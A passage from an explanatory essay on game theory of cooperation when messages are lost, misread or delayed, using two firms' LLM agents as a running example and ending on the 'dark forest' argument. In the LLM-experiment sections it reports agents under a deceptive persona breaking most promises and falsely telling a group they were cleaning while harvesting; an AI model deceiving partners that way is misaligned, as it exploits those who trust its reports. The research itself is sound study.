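Another reply is that real players do not follow the argument to its end. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, assigns each player a level of reasoning. In his main example, level-0 players cooperate without reasoning. Level-1 players choose the best response to level 0, and players at higher levels respond to some mix of the levels below theirs.

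Suppose Alder's agent is at level 2 and has sent one message without getting a reply. A level-0 partner will cooperate even if the message got lost. A level-1 partner will defect in that case, because it will think the intruder is probably hidden. The 53 percent risk therefore applies only if the partner is at level 1, and Alder's agent should cooperate if it thinks the chance of that is below 63 percent. Strzalecki proves that if players at high levels give enough weight to partners well below them, there is an equilibrium in which some finite number of messages is enough for everyone to cooperate. This holds even if some players have no limit on their reasoning, as long as they make up less than a third of the population.

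In his model, a long exchange of messages is nearly as good as common knowledge, as intuition suggests, but this result depends on what players believe about one another. If they all assume that their partner is exactly one level below them, the number of messages they need grows without limit as their level rises. Level-0 players must also lean toward cooperation, because in another equilibrium they always defect and so does everyone else. Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, restores cooperation in a similar way, by letting players skip some steps of the induction.

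Strzalecki cites experiments reported by Colin Camerer in which people played a version of the game several times with changing partners. In the early rounds, nobody who had seen six or more messages defected. With repetition, people required more and more messages before they would cooperate, until the number exceeded the maximum the experiment allowed. Limited reasoning may therefore help mainly when a game is new, and may do little for agents that play it hundreds of times a day.

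Lederman assumes that the players are rational but drops the assumption that they have common belief in each other's rationality. He imagines generals explaining to their queen that "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack". He argues that it can make sense to attack after a few messages, and that any model that rules this out must therefore contain a false assumption.

In his example, adapted to the two agents, Birch's agent has received one message and no answer to its confirmation. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Alder's agent is reckless and will shut down after a single unanswered message. This raises the chance that Alder's agent cooperates to 79 percent, so Birch's agent should cooperate too. If Alder's agent is more cautious but thinks Birch's agent may hold this belief, it can cooperate after sending two messages. Two agents can then cooperate even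 though both are rational and each is certain that the other is, as long as one of them thinks the other may doubt its rationality.

This solution gives up an assumption that most of game theory relies on. Cooperation becomes possible, but there is no definite prediction that it will happen, because that depends on the agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs, which an outsider can seldom observe. Lederman also accepts that players with common belief in each other's rationality would still fail to cooperate, so on his view a public guarantee that both agents are perfectly rational could make cooperation harder.

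### Strategic risk

The mail programs are artificial, but cooperation can break down in much the same way when two players judge their situation slightly differently. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) studies two neighboring groups that decide in every period whether to cooperate by staying peaceful or defect by launching a surprise attack.

V is the value of lasting peace. If peace brings a payoff of 1 per period, and each period counts 90 percent as much as the one before, V is 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10. F is the payoff of attacking first, W is the payoff when both attack at once, and S is the payoff of being attacked by surprise. The table gives one group's payoffs, and the other group's are the same.

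| | Neighbor cooperates | Neighbor defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Group cooperates** | V = 10 | S = 1 |
| **Group defects** | F = 9 | W = 4 |

If the value of peace is common knowledge, peace can last as long as F ≤ V. Here F is 9 and V is 10, so it can. W and S do not matter, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects a surprise attack.

Now suppose each group has its own estimate of the value of peace, which is very accurate but not perfect. Peace then requires

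(F − V) + (W − S) < 0.

The first term, the predatory motive, is the gain from attacking a peaceful neighbor. The second, the preemptive motive, is the gain from attacking a neighbor that is attacking anyway. In the example the sum is −1 + 3 = 2, so peace fails. Peace would require V to be above 12.

Suppose that in a single round, each group stays peaceful if its estimate of V is above some cutoff. A group whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether its neighbor's is higher or lower, so it sees a 50 percent chance of attack. If the cutoff were 10, this group would expect (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 from staying peaceful and (9 + 4) / 2 = 6.5 from attacking, so it would attack. Groups with slightly higher estimates would then face a greater risk of attack, and the cutoff would rise until it reached 12. More accurate estimates would not prevent this, because a group at the cutoff would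 be just as unsure whether its neighbor's estimate was higher or lower.

Neither group in this example is hostile or suspects the other of hostility. That does not guarantee peace, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as in any stag hunt.

With common knowledge, more weapons on both sides always make peace easier, because they make war worse even for the side that strikes first. Under strategic risk, more weapons can make peace easier or harder. The invented figures below show how, with V fixed at 10.

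| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | (F − V) + (W − S) | Can peace last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Light** | 9.5 | 6 | 5.7 | −0.2 | Yes |
| **Medium** | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 | No |
| **Extremely destructive** | −40 | −41 | −42 | −49 | Yes |

Moderately destructive weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker, so each group has more reason to strike before the other does. Extremely destructive weapons ruin both sides no matter who strikes first, so neither gains much by striking early.

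Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped keep the superpowers from fighting directly, while semi-automatic weapons have fueled civil wars in Africa. This is weak evidence for the model, because the model can fit many patterns depending on how fast damage grows with the stock of weapons. Baliga and Sjöström also find, in their model of disputed territory, that making conflict more damaging can make it either more or less likely.

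Unequal strength makes peace harder under common knowledge because it tempts the stronger group to attack, but it can make peace easier under strategic risk. A much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by striking first, though it still needs enough weapons to make an attack on it unprofitable. Similarly, peacekeepers who arrive late make peace harder under common knowledge because they spare the attacker a long war, but under strategic risk they may do more good by limiting what the victim stands to lose.

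Protection works best if it helps only the victim. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, compare missile shields with treaties under which an ally helps a country only if it is attacked first. A shield protects its owner from surprise attack but also from retaliation, which makes attacking more tempting. On balance, shields often make peace harder, especially when countries care a lot about the future. The treaty makes peace easier under strategic risk because it raises S without raising F. In the example, raising S from 1 to 3.5 for both groups would bring the sum down to −0.5, and peace could last. Alder and Birch could get a similar effect from an insurer that paid a firm only if it had shared its records and its partner had not.

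The treaty and the insurance work only if the ally or insurer can tell who defected first. If it cannot, it may help the aggressor, and the treaty is no better than a shield. The players also depend on accurate reports of what others did. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM agents in stag hunts chose to cooperate less often when the experimenters reversed more of the group's actions.

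## Misread actions and the conflicts they start

Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyze misperception with a version of the stag hunt in which players move in turn. The second player can respond to the first player's move, but may misread it.

Suppose Alder's agent moves first. Even if it sends its records, Birch's agent sees a defection with probability e, as when a mail filter strips the file. A real defection always looks like one. Since hostile players always defect, a move that looks like cooperation proves that the player is benign. A move that looks like defection could come from a hostile player or from an error, so mistrust rises from m to

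m / (m + (1 − m)e).

If m and e are both 10 percent, this is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or 53 percent. With g = 0.5 and l = 1, a benign player defects once it thinks its partner is more than one-third likely to defect. Birch's agent therefore withholds its own records, even though its partner is benign and sent everything.

Alder's agent has to allow for this before it moves. If it defects, Birch's agent will defect too and both will get 0. If it cooperates, it gets 1 when Birch's agent is benign and reads the move correctly, and it loses l otherwise. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

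m ≤ (1 − e(1 + l)) / ((1 + l)(1 − e)).

With the same numbers, the limit is 0.8 / 1.8, or 44 percent. Alder's agent has a mistrust of only 10 percent, so it cooperates and can expect a payoff of 0.62.

The first-strike advantage g does not appear in this formula because a first mover that defects never catches its partner cooperating. Taking turns can therefore make cooperation easier. At a mistrust of 40 percent, two players choosing at the same time would both defect, but a first mover would still cooperate. Mutual defection also stops being self-fulfilling, because a benign first mover whose mistrust is below the limit can end it by cooperating, and its partner will probably read the move correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that taking turns helps as long as e is below g / (1 + l), which is 25 percent here.

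More errors can lead to less conflict. In the example, a benign second mover retaliates against an apparent defection only if e is below about 22 percent. Above that, errors are so common that an apparent defection is weak evidence of hostility, and the second mover cooperates anyway. Cooperation between benign players fails 10 percent of the time when e is 10 percent, 20 percent when e is 20 percent, and never when e is 23 percent. However, when the second mover always cooperates, a hostile first mover also escapes retaliation.

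Researchers know little about how large e is in practice. Acemoglu and Wolitzky guess that it is higher between groups with little shared history and where actions are hard to observe, as in covert or cyber operations.

### One misreading in a long relationship

A single round ends before anyone can clear up an error. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore repeat the game, and the players take turns moving first. Each player keeps its type throughout and cares only about its payoff in the current round. The players see only the first move of each round, which simplifies the model without changing its main results.

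**Public errors.** Suppose Alder's agent cooperates in round 1, Birch's agent misreads the move, and both know what Birch's agent saw. Birch's agent now has a mistrust of 53 percent, above the 44 percent limit, so it defects when it moves first in round 2. Alder's agent knows that even a benign partner would defect at this point, so it learns nothing from the defection and keeps its mistrust at 10 percent. It cooperates again in round 3, and Birch's agent has a 90 percent chance of reading the move correctly. If it does, it knows that Alder's agent is benign and goes back to cooperating. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that with public errors, two benign players eventually settle on cooperation with probability 1.

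**Private errors.** Suppose only Birch's agent knows what it saw, and e is 5 percent, which puts the first mover's limit at 47 percent.

| Round | First mover | What happens | Mistrust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Alder's agent | It cooperates, but Birch's agent sees a defection and defects | Birch's agent: 69% |
| **2** | Birch's agent | It defects, and so does Alder's agent | Alder's agent: 53% |
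| **3** | Alder's agent | It defects, and so does Birch's agent | Birch's agent: 69% |
| **4 onward** | Each in turn | Both defect | No change |

In round 2, Alder's agent sees an unexplained defection. A benign partner would have defected only if there had been an error in round 1 or round 2, which has a 9.75 percent chance. The agent's mistrust rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0975), or 53 percent, so it defects in round 3. Birch's agent learns nothing from this, because by now a benign partner would defect just as a hostile one would. Neither agent makes another move that could correct the other's belief, so two benign players stay in conflict permanently.

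This trap requires a misunderstanding as well as a misperception, as the case of public errors shows. Such misunderstandings are common in disputes about who started a conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, as saying, "We all have different starting points for evil."

Making errors rarer can create the trap, because a defection is then less likely to be an error and more likely to come from hostility. If e were 10 percent, the mistrust of Alder's agent would reach only 37 percent after round 2. That is below the limit of 44 percent, so the agent would try cooperating again. In this example, the trap exists at any error rate below about 6.6 percent.

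However, rare errors also start fewer traps. Once a player has correctly seen its partner cooperate, it knows for good that the partner is benign, so only an error in the first round leads to permanent conflict. If mistrust is 10 percent and reflects the true share of hostile players, 19 out of 100 pairs include a hostile player and end in conflict anyway. When e is 5 percent, about four pairs of benign players are also trapped, and they make up 18 percent of lasting conflicts. When e is 1 percent, that share is 4 percent. Kydd's claim that few conflicts are tragic, especially as information improves, therefore still holds in this example.

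The claim fails when players forget how their conflict began. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups whose successive generations know little about the past. In the simplest version, each player remembers only the most recent first move it saw from the other. An LLM agent that started each session with only its partner's latest message would be in a similar position.

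Such a player can tell that it is in a conflict, but not how long the conflict has lasted. Soon after a fresh start, there have been few chances for an error, so a defection suggests hostility. After many rounds, an error has probably occurred, so a defection is only weak evidence of the partner's type. The first mover then cooperates regardless of what it last saw, and the cycle begins again. The table below applies the model to two benign players with m = 0.1, g = 0.5 and l = 1.

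| Chance of a misreading | Rounds from one fresh start to the next | Share of rounds without mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 3 | 9.7% |
| **1%** | 12 | 6.3% |
| **0.1%** | 118 | 5.7% |

Making errors 50 times rarer reduces the share of failed rounds by less than half, and making them rarer still would not bring it below 5.6 percent. When errors are rarer, fewer conflicts start, but each one lasts longer because players take longer to accept that an error may have started it.

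Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that tragic conflict can remain common even when information is very good, which is closer to Mearsheimer's view than to Kydd's. In the example, tragic conflict accounts for about a fifth of all conflict as errors become extremely rare, though most conflict still involves a hostile player.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate their model with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars between 1851 and 1902. After the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was murdered in 1948, mobs rioted in Bogotá. The Conservatives took the unrest for a Liberal move against them, and a long civil war followed. Hard-liners negotiated the power-sharing agreement that ended it in 1957, so peace did not require either side to soften its aims. The case fits the model but does not test it, since Acemoglu and Wolitzky chose it as an example.

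The model implies that if memories are short, a mediator may achieve little by only making misreadings rarer, but can achieve much more by also reducing mistrust. Helping each side learn what the other saw may do the most good, because it turns private errors into public ones. Alder and Birch could try this with a shared log in which each records what it received, provided that both believe the entries.

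### Would patient players escape the trap?

These results assume that players care only about the current round, so nobody accepts a loss now to learn something useful for later. The permanent trap depends heavily on this assumption. With e at 5 percent, one more attempt to cooperate in round 3 would lose Alder's agent 0.11 on average, but it would have a 44 percent chance of restoring cooperation, which is worth nearly 1 per round from then on. Given the agent's beliefs at that point, the attempt would be worthwhile if it gave the next round just over a quarter of the weight of the current one.

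Patient players might still get stuck, for example if each waited for the other to take the risk. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that forward-looking leaders could break a trap, especially with gestures that are hard to misread. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of South Africa's national rugby team at the 1995 World Cup, although Black South Africans associated it with apartheid. They leave a formal model of such leadership to future research.

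Patience helps less in a related game. One player claims part of a resource, and the other sees the size of the claim imperfectly and either accepts it or fights. If both know what the second player saw, patient players can divide the resource with almost no conflict by having the second player fight whenever a claim appears to exceed a certain size. If only the second player knows what it saw, it is tempted to let apparent violations pass, which encourages the first player to claim more. For a large class of strategies, the second player then gets nothing in any equilibrium.

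### Tit-for-tat and forgiveness

Most experiments on errors use a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the prospect of future rounds can make cooperation worthwhile. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for this game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. The table below shows two agents playing tit-for-tat with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the opening section. In round 1, Alder's agent mistakes its partner's cooperation for defection.

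| Round | Alder's agent | Birch's agent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Cooperates | Cooperates, but appears to defect | 1, 1 |
| **2** | Defects | Cooperates | 1.5, −0.5 |
| **3** | Cooperates | Defects | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **4** | Defects | Cooperates | 1.5, −0.5 |
| **5** | Cooperates | Defects | −0.5, 1.5 |

Each agent answers the other's last retaliation, and the pattern continues until another error occurs. Their average payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. If Birch's agent then misreads a cooperative move in round 3, both will defect from round 4 on. If errors can only make cooperation look like defection, the agents will never return to cooperation. If errors can also make defection look like cooperation, one may restore cooperation, but in the long run each agent still cooperates only half the time, however rare errors are.

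More forgiving strategies recover from a single misreading, but a partner can exploit them.

| Strategy | After one misreading | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous tit-for-tat**, here overlooking one defection in three at random | Two retaliations on average, then cooperation | A partner that always defects gets 1.5 in a third of rounds |
| **Tit-for-two-tats**, which retaliates only after two defections in a row | No retaliation | A partner that defects every other round averages 1.25, more than it would get by cooperating |
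| **Pavlov**, which changes its action after a low payoff | Two bad rounds, then cooperation | It cooperates every other round with a partner that always defects |

Another option is contrition, in which a player that defects by accident accepts the retaliation without hitting back. In the tournaments and simulations in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, generous tit-for-tat did better when the other players had not adapted to errors, and contrite tit-for-tat did better when they had. These errors were mistakes in carrying out an action. Contrition is less useful when one player privately misreads another's action, because the player who was misread doesn't know it and has no reason to accept retaliation.

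People become more forgiving when they know that errors happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had volunteers at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer reversed one move in eight. Both players saw the resulting move, but only the player who made it learned that it was an error. In the versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, players cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in games without errors. Few players used tit-for-tat, and the most common cooperative strategies were to retaliate only after two or three defections.

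Cooperation still fell when errors became frequent enough. With the payoffs most favorable to cooperation, people cooperated 78 percent of the time without errors, 82 percent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59 percent when it reversed one in eight.

### An experiment with LLM agents

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested whether messages help LLM agents recover from errors. All their agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small model from Google. Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and its partner got 0. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be and were told that the chance of another round was 70 percent.

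In each round, the program had a 10 percent chance of reversing each agent's chosen action. Both agents saw the resulting actions and were told that players sometimes act unintentionally, but the record didn't show which actions were errors. In half the games, each agent could also send its partner one sentence per round.

The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. Neutral agents had no special instructions. Benevolent agents were told to care about the other agent's payoff as much as their own and to avoid deceiving that agent, but to defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents were told to put their own payoff first and that they could consider misleading the other agent. Each pairing of personas played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

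In one game without messages, two neutral agents fell into much the same pattern as in the tit-for-tat table. It began in round 6, when one agent deliberately defected to "probe the opponent's strategy". The agents then retaliated out of step with each other. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly kept cooperating for the rest of the game.

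Across all games, neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection 22 percent of the time with messages, up from 9 percent without them. This is a clear improvement, but the agents still usually kept defecting in the next round. Among benevolent agents, messages raised the share of rounds in which they meant to cooperate only from 28 to 33 percent.

The deceptive agents broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke about 1 percent and benevolent agents none. The deceivers' private written reasoning did not help predict which promises they would break. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations could distinguish planned lies from promises broken only because an action was reversed, although there were just 25 cases of the second kind.

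Lying did not benefit the liar in the two-player game, because the victim could stop cooperating. The researchers used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful personas spread. Deceptive agents died out with messages but could take over the population in about a quarter of the simulations without them.

The result was different in a public goods game, where four agents shared a supply of apples. In each round, an agent could cooperate by cleaning up waste, which earned it nothing, or defect by harvesting apples. At least two agents had to clean to stop waste from building up and shrinking the supply. The table below shows average payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joined three others.

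| Group | Deceiver, no messages | Deceiver, messages | Each other agent, no messages | Each other agent, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With three benevolent agents** | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| **With three neutral agents** | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

Messages roughly doubled the deceiver's payoff and left the others worse off. In 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceiver told the group that it was cleaning. The other agents cleaned more often than they did without messages, and the deceiver harvested what they saved. They could not exclude it, because a clean environment benefits everyone. When two firms exchange records, either can stop if the other cheats, but a group that publishes its records for all members cannot withhold them from just one.

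The deceivers had permission to mislead, so the 84 percent figure reflects how the model plays an assigned role, not how often agents would deceive unprompted. Both agents always saw the same actions, so the experiment did not test private misreadings and provides little evidence about the trap that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe.

Results from a single small model are also weak evidence for general claims. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in the same prisoner's dilemma and found cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 percent.

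Errors seem to do harm with models other than Gemma, too. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The more successful strategies then spread through simulated populations. Reversing 10 percent of actions made aggressive strategies more likely to take over for all 12 combinations of model and prompting style. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the simplest prompt, the aggressive strategies' share of takeovers rose from 2 to 24 percent. The models wrote their strategies in advance, so the simulations do not show how the models would respond to an error during a game.

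Whether a conciliatory message restores cooperation also depends on the model. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents the result of a prisoner's dilemma round, let them apologize and offer compensation, and then recorded their next move. After one agent had defected against a cooperator, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation between GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, but not between Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3 agents. Mistral agents apologized even when the other agent had exploited them, and then defected.

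## Distance: slow replies and partners out of reach

Two agents can receive every message, read it correctly and still fail to cooperate because the messages take too long. The delay may come from physical distance, a slow connection or an agent that is slow to decide. It postpones retaliation, so an agent that defects benefits for longer. It also means that each agent responds to how its partner behaved some time ago. And it leaves time for fewer exchanges, so the agents learn less about what the other wants.

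### How delay rewards defection

Suppose the agents of Alder and Birch exchange records every day, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the opening section: 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and 1.5 for defecting alone. Each agent cooperates until it sees the other defect, and then defects for good. Each round counts 90 percent as much as the one before.

An agent that defects gains an extra 0.5 in every round until its partner retaliates. From then on, it loses the 1 per round that it would have earned by cooperating. The table below adds up both amounts, giving later rounds less weight.

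| Rounds of defection before retaliation | Total gain | Total loss | Does defecting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 9.00 | No |
| **5** | 2.05 | 5.90 | No |
| **10** | 3.26 | 3.49 | No |
| **11** | 3.43 | 3.14 | Yes |
| **20** | 4.39 | 1.22 | Yes |

Each extra round of delay adds to the gain and shortens the punishment. With these numbers, cooperation can survive a delay of ten rounds but not eleven. More patient agents can tolerate longer delays. If each round counted 99 percent as much as the one before, the limit would be 109 rounds.

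Old information can prevent cooperation even between agents that have no wish to exploit each other. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each day that Birch gives its agent new instructions that turn it hostile. If Alder's agent knows that Birch's agent was benign yesterday, its mistrust is 1 percent. If its latest news is 41 days old, its mistrust is 34 percent, just over the limit of one third for a benign player with g = 0.5 and l = 1.

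Slow exchanges also make mistakes last longer. In the earlier example with public errors, two benign agents had a 90 percent chance of recovering from a misreading within two rounds. Two rounds take two days if the agents exchange records daily, but a century if each round takes fifty years.

### Faster reactions in the laboratory

People cooperate more when they can react faster. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had students in California play 60-second prisoner's dilemmas, with a new anonymous partner each time. In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw each other's switches almost at once. A second version divided the minute into eight parts, and players saw each other's actions only at the end of each part. In a third, they chose once for the whole minute.

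Players earned 10 points per minute when both cooperated, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. The other two payoffs varied. The table shows the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation once they had some practice.

| Payoff for defecting alone | Payoff for mutual defection | Continuous | Eight parts | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **14** | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| **18** | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
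| **14** | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| **18** | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Standard theory predicts no cooperation in any of these games, because the players know when the game ends. Each wants to defect just before the end, so each tries to defect slightly before the other, which leads both to defect from the start. Friedman and Oprea explain why players still cooperated in the continuous version. A player who cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects as fast as it can, loses at most (x + y − 10)τ compared with defecting at the ideal moment. Here τ is the player's reaction time as a share of the minute, x is the payoff for defecting alone, and y is the payoff for mutual defection.

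Players in the continuous version reacted in about 0.6 seconds, or 1 percent of the minute. With x = 18 and y = 4, they could lose at most 0.12 points by waiting for their partner to defect. When the minute was divided into eight parts, players could lose 1.5 points by waiting, which gave them a real reason to defect early.

Friedman and Oprea then used this reasoning to predict how cooperation would change as they divided the minute into 2 to 60 parts. Cooperation never took hold with two or four parts. With more parts it rose almost in a straight line, as they had predicted, and with one-second parts it came close to the continuous level. Their explanation is more convincing because its predictions held up on new data.

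Quick reactions also meant that players risked little by offering cooperation. The computer chose each player's first action at random, so most pairs did not start out cooperating. Of these pairs, 95 percent eventually cooperated, typically within three seconds. When a player defected well before the end, the pair usually returned to cooperation.

Cooperation that benefits the players can harm other people. Friedman and Oprea mention a computer system that let US airlines track and adjust fares quickly in the early 1990s. According to the US Department of Justice, it helped the airlines keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion.

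### Waiting on purpose

Patient players can cooperate even when they learn of each other's actions late. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) studies games in which each player learns of the other's actions after a random lag that the other cannot observe. If Alder's agent retaliated as soon as it saw a defection, Birch's agent could not tell whether it was facing retaliation or a new attack.

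Their solution is to respond late on purpose. Suppose news takes at most two days. The agents treat their relationship as three separate games, the first played on days 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second starting on day 2, and the third on day 3, each also played every three days. On day 4, they respond only to what happened on day 1. By then, both have seen it, and each knows that the other has. Each game therefore works like one without any lag, except that its rounds are three days apart.

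If the lag has a known upper limit, sufficiently patient players can reach any result that patient players could reach without a lag. In the prisoner's dilemma above, agents that see each other's actions immediately can cooperate if each round counts at least a third as much as the one before. With a lag of up to 9 rounds, each round must count at least 89.6 percent as much as the one before, and with a lag of up to 99 rounds, at least 98.9 percent.

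News must also carry a date so that players know which round it refers to. If lags have no upper limit, or some news never arrives, the proofs need further assumptions, for example that players can also send each other fast messages. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) reaches a similar result for fixed delays that differ between pairs of players.

The theorem is consistent with Friedman and Oprea's results. Their game ended after a minute, so every second of delay used up part of it, while the theorem applies to relationships with no fixed end. The theorem also shows only that cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium too, and to avoid it the players would have to agree in advance on how long to wait.

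### LLM agents with slow connections

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) adapted the continuous game for pairs of LLM agents running on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The agents chose an action every second for 60 seconds. Each choice took effect and became visible to the other agent after a fixed delay of 0 to 20 seconds. The payoff was 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting alone. The prompts mentioned the delay and told each agent to maximize its own reward, but gave no hint that it could exploit the delay.

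With both models, mutual cooperation was most common when there was no delay. It fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. The share of time in which both agents defected hardly changed. Most of the change in cooperation was instead matched by a change in exploitation, where one agent defected while the other cooperated.

Like Friedman and Oprea, Nishimoto and colleagues explain the fall by arguing that slower retaliation makes defection more tempting. One agent misread the delay as goodwill. "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience," it wrote, and then defected again. The agents mostly followed something close to tit-for-tat, so at moderate delays one defection set off a chain of exploitation and counter-exploitation. At long delays, the temptation to defect was even stronger, but retaliation came so late that these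 chains were less common.

To check this explanation, the researchers built a simple model in which agents usually play tit-for-tat and, when they don't, defect more often as the delay grows. The model reproduced the fall and partial recovery. This makes the explanation plausible, but the researchers chose the model's settings to fit the pattern.

The recovery may depend on how short the games were. With a 20-second delay, a defection chosen at the start takes effect after 20 seconds, and retaliation after 40. The next reply would take effect only as the game ends, so a long chain of retaliation is impossible. The agents also saw a history of only the last 15 seconds. By the time retaliation arrived, the start of the defection that provoked it had dropped out of that history, so the retaliation could look unprovoked. Longer games would show whether cooperation still recovers.

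The evidence is thin in other ways. The researchers ran only ten trials at each delay and gave every agent the same personality: very agreeable, very neurotic and not at all conscientious. They say the agents often went back to cooperating after a single defection because of their high agreeableness. Less agreeable agents might not show the same recovery. The researchers recommend compensating for unequal delays, for instance by moving a server, but both agents had the same delay in every trial.

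### The dark forest

In the most extreme case, a reply takes centuries and a single defection can end the game. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) applies this idea to civilizations around different stars. It concludes that they should hide, and destroy any other civilization they find. The argument rests on six premises:

1. Survival comes before every other goal.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the matter in the universe is finite.
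3. No civilization can find out whether another is benign or hostile.
4. A weak civilization can become dangerous in less time than it takes to exchange messages.
5. A first strike is cheap and usually decisive.
6. Civilizations cannot communicate in time, and no authority can enforce an agreement between them.

Several writers have modeled the story using game theory. Navarro and Pereau (2026) analyze games of survival, deterrence and first contact in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*. *Dark Forest Theory*, an essay revised in September 2026, reconstructs the argument with computer-checked proofs. It shows that the first two premises, which the novel presents as axioms, do not establish the conclusion without the others.

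The novel calls its central mechanism the "chain of suspicion". Like Schelling's householder and burglar, each side may strike because it fears that the other is about to. Suppose the chance that a neighbor is hostile is 10 percent. One shortcut is to assume that a benign neighbor strikes out of fear with a probability equal to the latest estimate of the chance of attack. That estimate then climbs from 10 percent to 19, 27 and 34 percent, and eventually approaches 100.

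This result depends on how easily benign civilizations become frightened. The shortcut assumes that they differ slightly in this, and that some would strike at the slightest danger, much as in Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races. If they are all alike, the chain either stops at 10 percent or jumps straight to 100, depending on how likely a strike is to succeed.

In the essay's model, a strike succeeds with probability q, and a failed strike provokes one in return, which also succeeds with probability q. If the neighbor strikes with probability r, a civilization that waits dies with probability r × q. One that strikes first dies with probability (1 − q) × q. Leaving aside any other downsides of a strike, striking first is safer when r is above 1 − q.

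If r is 10 percent and q is 70 percent, a civilization that waits has a 7 percent risk of being destroyed, and one that strikes has a 21 percent risk. No benign civilization then has a reason to strike, so the chain stops. If q rises to 95 percent, the risk is 9.5 percent for waiting and less than 5 percent for striking, so every civilization strikes.

Restraint is fragile even when q is 70 percent, because the game is then a stag hunt in which striking is defection, and mutual striking is also an equilibrium. If civilizations judge q slightly differently, the strategic risk described earlier leads them to strike whenever q is above 45 percent.

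The case for hiding is much stronger than the case for striking. Suppose that broadcasting raises a civilization's chance of discovery by 1 percentage point, and that discovery brings a 7 percent risk of destruction. Broadcasting then adds 0.07 percentage points to the risk of destruction. Hiding is better if the civilization values survival at least 1,430 times as much as the benefits of contact plus whatever it saves by not hiding. A civilization that puts survival first would therefore hide, whatever it thinks about striking.

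### Do the premises hold?

Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that any technological civilization would seek self-preservation and resources, whatever its ultimate goals. But a civilization can value survival highly and still accept a small risk for the sake of knowledge or moral principle. Even a civilization that puts survival first has reason not to strike, because a failed strike also endangers its survival. However terrible extinction is, striking is safer only if the danger exceeds 1 − q.

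Finite resources matter less than the novel implies. The essay's formal model does not include them, and at most they make hostility more likely. Two civilizations hundreds of light-years apart could grow for a long time before they wanted the same matter.

The premise about unknowable intentions has more support. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) consider proposals to send messages to extraterrestrials. They argue that an unknown language can be learned only by interacting with its users, and that interstellar distances make this too slow to be useful. Without understanding, fear could push both sides into a Hobbesian trap. They conclude that people underestimate the risk of contact, and that it would be dangerous to publish even the location of an alien civilization. Their argument is a good reason to think distance would keep mistrust from falling, but it doesn't establish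 how high mistrust would be at the start.

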